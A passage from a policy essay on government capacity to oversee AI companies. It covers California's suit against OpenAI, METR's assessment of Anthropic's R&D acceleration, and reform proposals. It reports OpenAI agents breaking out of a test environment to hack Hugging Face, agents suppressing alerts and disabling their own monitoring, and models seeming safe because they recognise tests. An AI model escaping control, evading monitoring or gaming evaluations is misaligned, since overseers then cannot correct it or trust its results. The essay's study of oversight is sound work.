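No public body stopped the attack while it was happening, and it isn't clear that any could have. Afterwards, the federal government's specialist centre had no power to compel OpenAI to do anything, and its director's resignation became public on the same day as the break-in. Trump's main response was a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not said how it will check whether companies comply. He also created the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice-president and the treasury secretary among its members, with the director of national intelligence in charge. These officials have the authority to coordinate a response, but none of them holds office because of technical knowledge of AI.

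California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, got furthest, and he used general legal tools. He sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law and the concept of public nuisance, both much older than the AI industry. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. OpenAI replies that every major AI company faces the same challenge, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

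According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI also told investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, but it had told the public about only 27 of these cases. So a prosecutor's office with no special mandate over AI learned something important that the specialist bodies had not made public. This weakens the sceptics' claim about knowledge, at least where a company already has the missing facts in its files.

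It gives less support to the claims about speed and judgment. The agents needed less than three days, while the state took almost four months to get to court, and the case could last for years. The penalties also fit the offence badly. The law allows up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI entities would owe at most $400,000 between them. A court might count far more violations, such as one for each customer a false statement reached, and an order to change how the company tests its models would matter more than the money. But a judge writing such an order would have to decide what safe testing requires. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), but whether it was depends on technical evidence about what the company's engineers knew before July.

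The closest outside examination of OpenAI's controls came from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research. They spent three weeks inside the company, with its permission, and found weaknesses in the system that had been monitoring its agents. OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows the limits of access that depends on a company's permission. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because a company whose models help build better models could advance too quickly for others to oversee. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there. They held about 15 interviews and looked at internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but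 Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR based this on an index that combines many tests, on which Anthropic's scores had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. It also thought that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

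Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing it might have sped up the race that worried METR. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

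A small difference in wording between the public and private versions of an Anthropic risk report shows why outside access matters. Anthropic's safety policy includes a warning threshold linked to a doubling of the pace of progress. The public version, in August, put the acceleration at "not yet" a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that they might already have crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from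 future models.

An official who read only the public report in August would have been reassured and could not have known how close the call was. Better general training would not have helped, because the report left out the relevant numbers. In other cases, specific knowledge would have helped. When METR reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report in May, it found that a staff survey the company had cited was weak evidence for its conclusion. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and METR knew from its own research that people answer such surveys unreliably. A good government statistician could have spotted the first two problems, but spotting the third took experience with AI research.

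Legal powers would solve only part of this. If a government could require Anthropic to show its inspectors everything, and those inspectors could keep it confidential, officials would know what METR knows, but they would still have to interpret it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible readings, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's are unsure how to put it together. This is a strong example for sceptics about judgment, although the people who are unsure here are specialists.

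### How rules become rigid

Most of these bodies are new, but they belong to old governments. Pahlka (2024), a former official who has spent years trying to improve American public services, explains in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* why adding rules to such governments often makes them less able to act. She writes about government's own use of AI, but the mechanism she describes would also affect its oversight of AI companies.

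She argues that reasonable rules become rigid as they pass down a hierarchy. American law gives agencies a list of about 300 security measures for their software, and a skilled team should choose the relevant ones. But several layers of managers have to approve each launch, and most of them lack the expertise to know which measures matter. A manager who insists on all 300 can't be blamed if something goes wrong. The team therefore spends months or years on the full list and has less time for testing, which would have made the software safer.

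Hiring works similarly. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers in a contest to find security flaws in Pentagon software. When he applied for a job there, a personnel officer rejected him because they could not see how the programming tools on his CV matched the official description. After the Pentagon's digital team intervened, he was told to sell computers in a shop for a few years and then reapply. Although the hiring rules were meant to prevent favouritism, he got the job only after increasingly senior officials stepped in.

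Pahlka expected the safeguards on AI to turn out the same way. One official, who had heard that AI was risky, told health researchers that they could not use "algorithms", a word that covers almost any calculation. She notes that formal public consultation on a federal rule takes four years on average, and the AI system would be long out of date by then. She proposes finding out what stops an agency from doing its job and removing that obstacle. When congressional staff asked her how to force one agency to perform better, she found that it had almost no freedom to move its own money, and suggested a flexible fund instead of another order.

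Her examples are anecdotes chosen to show failure, so we can't use them to judge how often rules prevent real harm. But she also compares two projects within one government. The tax agency built a simple online filing service with its own team, and 90 per cent of the users surveyed rated it excellent or above average. The education department used conventional contracts for a new student aid form and lost track of 70,000 emails from applicants' parents. Competence evidently varies a great deal within the same state, and it does not always last. The Trump administration has since closed the tax service.

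Pahlka's argument supports spending on general competence, because an agency that can't hire Jack Cable will not build a good AI testing team either. It also suggests that a government can avoid the problem without waiting for wider reform by creating a new body with its own pay and hiring rules, as Britain did with its institute. That is much cheaper than wider reform, but a government can't do this for every problem, and the rest of the state still has to act on what the new body finds.

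### Slow adoption and rushed adoption

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, worries that the same weakness could leave the US federal government far behind the companies it has to oversee. Forethought wants the government to hire more technical staff, buy AI products more easily and modernise its data. It also wants careful testing before officials use AI for high-stakes work, because someone could tamper with the systems and faster government adoption might feed an arms race.

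Forethought expects adoption to remain slow, so it recommends preparing for two bad scenarios. In one, state capacity collapses and the federal government becomes largely ineffective and vulnerable. Others would then have to compensate, for example by developing private or foreign alternatives to key public functions, or by working on safety directly with AI companies. METR's arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic already look a little like the second option, and they show that its main drawback is that the company decides what the public may know.

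In the other scenario, the government does almost nothing until a crisis and then adopts AI in a hurry. Officials who have never used such systems would give them important work with little testing. Forethought proposes emergency teams of AI experts who could join the government quickly, and a short list of the worst mistakes to avoid. Both are specific capabilities that someone has to prepare in advance, and they resemble what Mengesha and colleagues recommend for other AI crises.

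Events in 2026 contain only hints of both scenarios. The American centre lost its leaders and stopped publishing just as the technology it was meant to test became more dangerous. Within a few months of the summer's incidents, the White House set up a new force at the highest level. But this was a late reorganisation, not yet a rush to put AI in charge of anything.

### AI tools for the people who decide

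80,000 Hours argues that ordinary institutional reform takes years, but AI might improve decisions much sooner by helping officials forecast, check claims, find errors in arguments or negotiate agreements. People who develop such tools early and persuade important institutions to use them could make a difference before the most dangerous systems arrive. If this is right, it answers the main objection to relying on general competence, which is that reforms will come too late.

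Some evidence suggests that governments can move at this speed. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026) reports that by the spring or early summer of 2026, British government staff were using frontier models in weekly sessions to look for flaws in the government's own public code. The sessions were running within about two months of the institute's first report on Mythos Preview. Specialists from the institute and the NCSC worked alongside the departments' staff. So the tools spread quickly for a task with a clear result, since a program either has a given flaw or doesn't, and in a country that already had people who understood the tools.

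AI forecasters now match superforecasters on ordinary questions, but nobody can score their estimates of a catastrophe that has never happened. A minister who asks an AI system whether a new model is safe to release also has to trust the answer, and the system may come from the company that wants to release the model. The minister would also want to know that the system could not interfere with its own monitoring. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

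80,000 Hours recognises other problems too. Companies may build many of these tools anyway because businesses will pay for them, so a funder's money would add little. The tools could also strengthen institutions with bad aims or help AI developers move faster. The best candidates for funding are therefore tools that businesses have little reason to buy, such as systems that help rival governments verify an agreement, and support for the public bodies that would otherwise adopt AI last. Both are fairly targeted uses of a general technology.

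### Resilience, bans and specialist controls

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a different argument about time. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving fast, but they think people and organisations change slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. So they think society has time to adapt if it starts now. They call for institutional reform and for resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

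The hacking results support their argument. The institute can't prevent every criminal or foreign government from getting a capable model, and new models appear every few weeks. A hospital that repairs its software promptly, keeps backups and can treat patients while its computers are down is safer whichever model is used to attack it, and also safer from fires and power cuts. These precautions help even if nobody correctly predicts which company will build the most dangerous system, or when.

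But slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. No ministry or business had to change how it worked before OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face. The agents did it from inside OpenAI's own test environment, with a model that the company was still evaluating. If the worst dangers come out of laboratories in this way, society will have much less time than Kapoor and his co-authors expect. Resilience also depends on enough of society surviving to recover, so it offers little protection against a disaster that nobody survives.

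People who expect that kind of disaster tend to want a halt. MIRI argues for an international agreement to stop the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. An open statement in October 2025, whose signatories included several of the field's best-known scientists, called for a ban on superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. In September 2026, according to Brinsa, even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Others prefer specialist controls short of a ban, such as compulsory testing before release or a legal right for inspectors to see what METR saw.

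These groups disagree mostly about where the danger will come from and how much warning there will be, and only partly about how competent governments are. Someone who expects many moderate harms spread over years should put resilience first, but anyone who thinks a single company's experiment could end in disaster will find resilience far too weak and will want to control the experiment.

Their proposals do all require people who can assess AI models and the companies building them. Hospitals can repair the right systems only if somebody can tell them what the newest models can attack. A testing rule needs people who can tell a safe model from one that only appears safe because it has recognised the test. A ban on dangerous research needs inspectors who can find out how fast a company is progressing. In November 2026, the outsiders who had come closest to doing that were not free to publish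 most of their best evidence.
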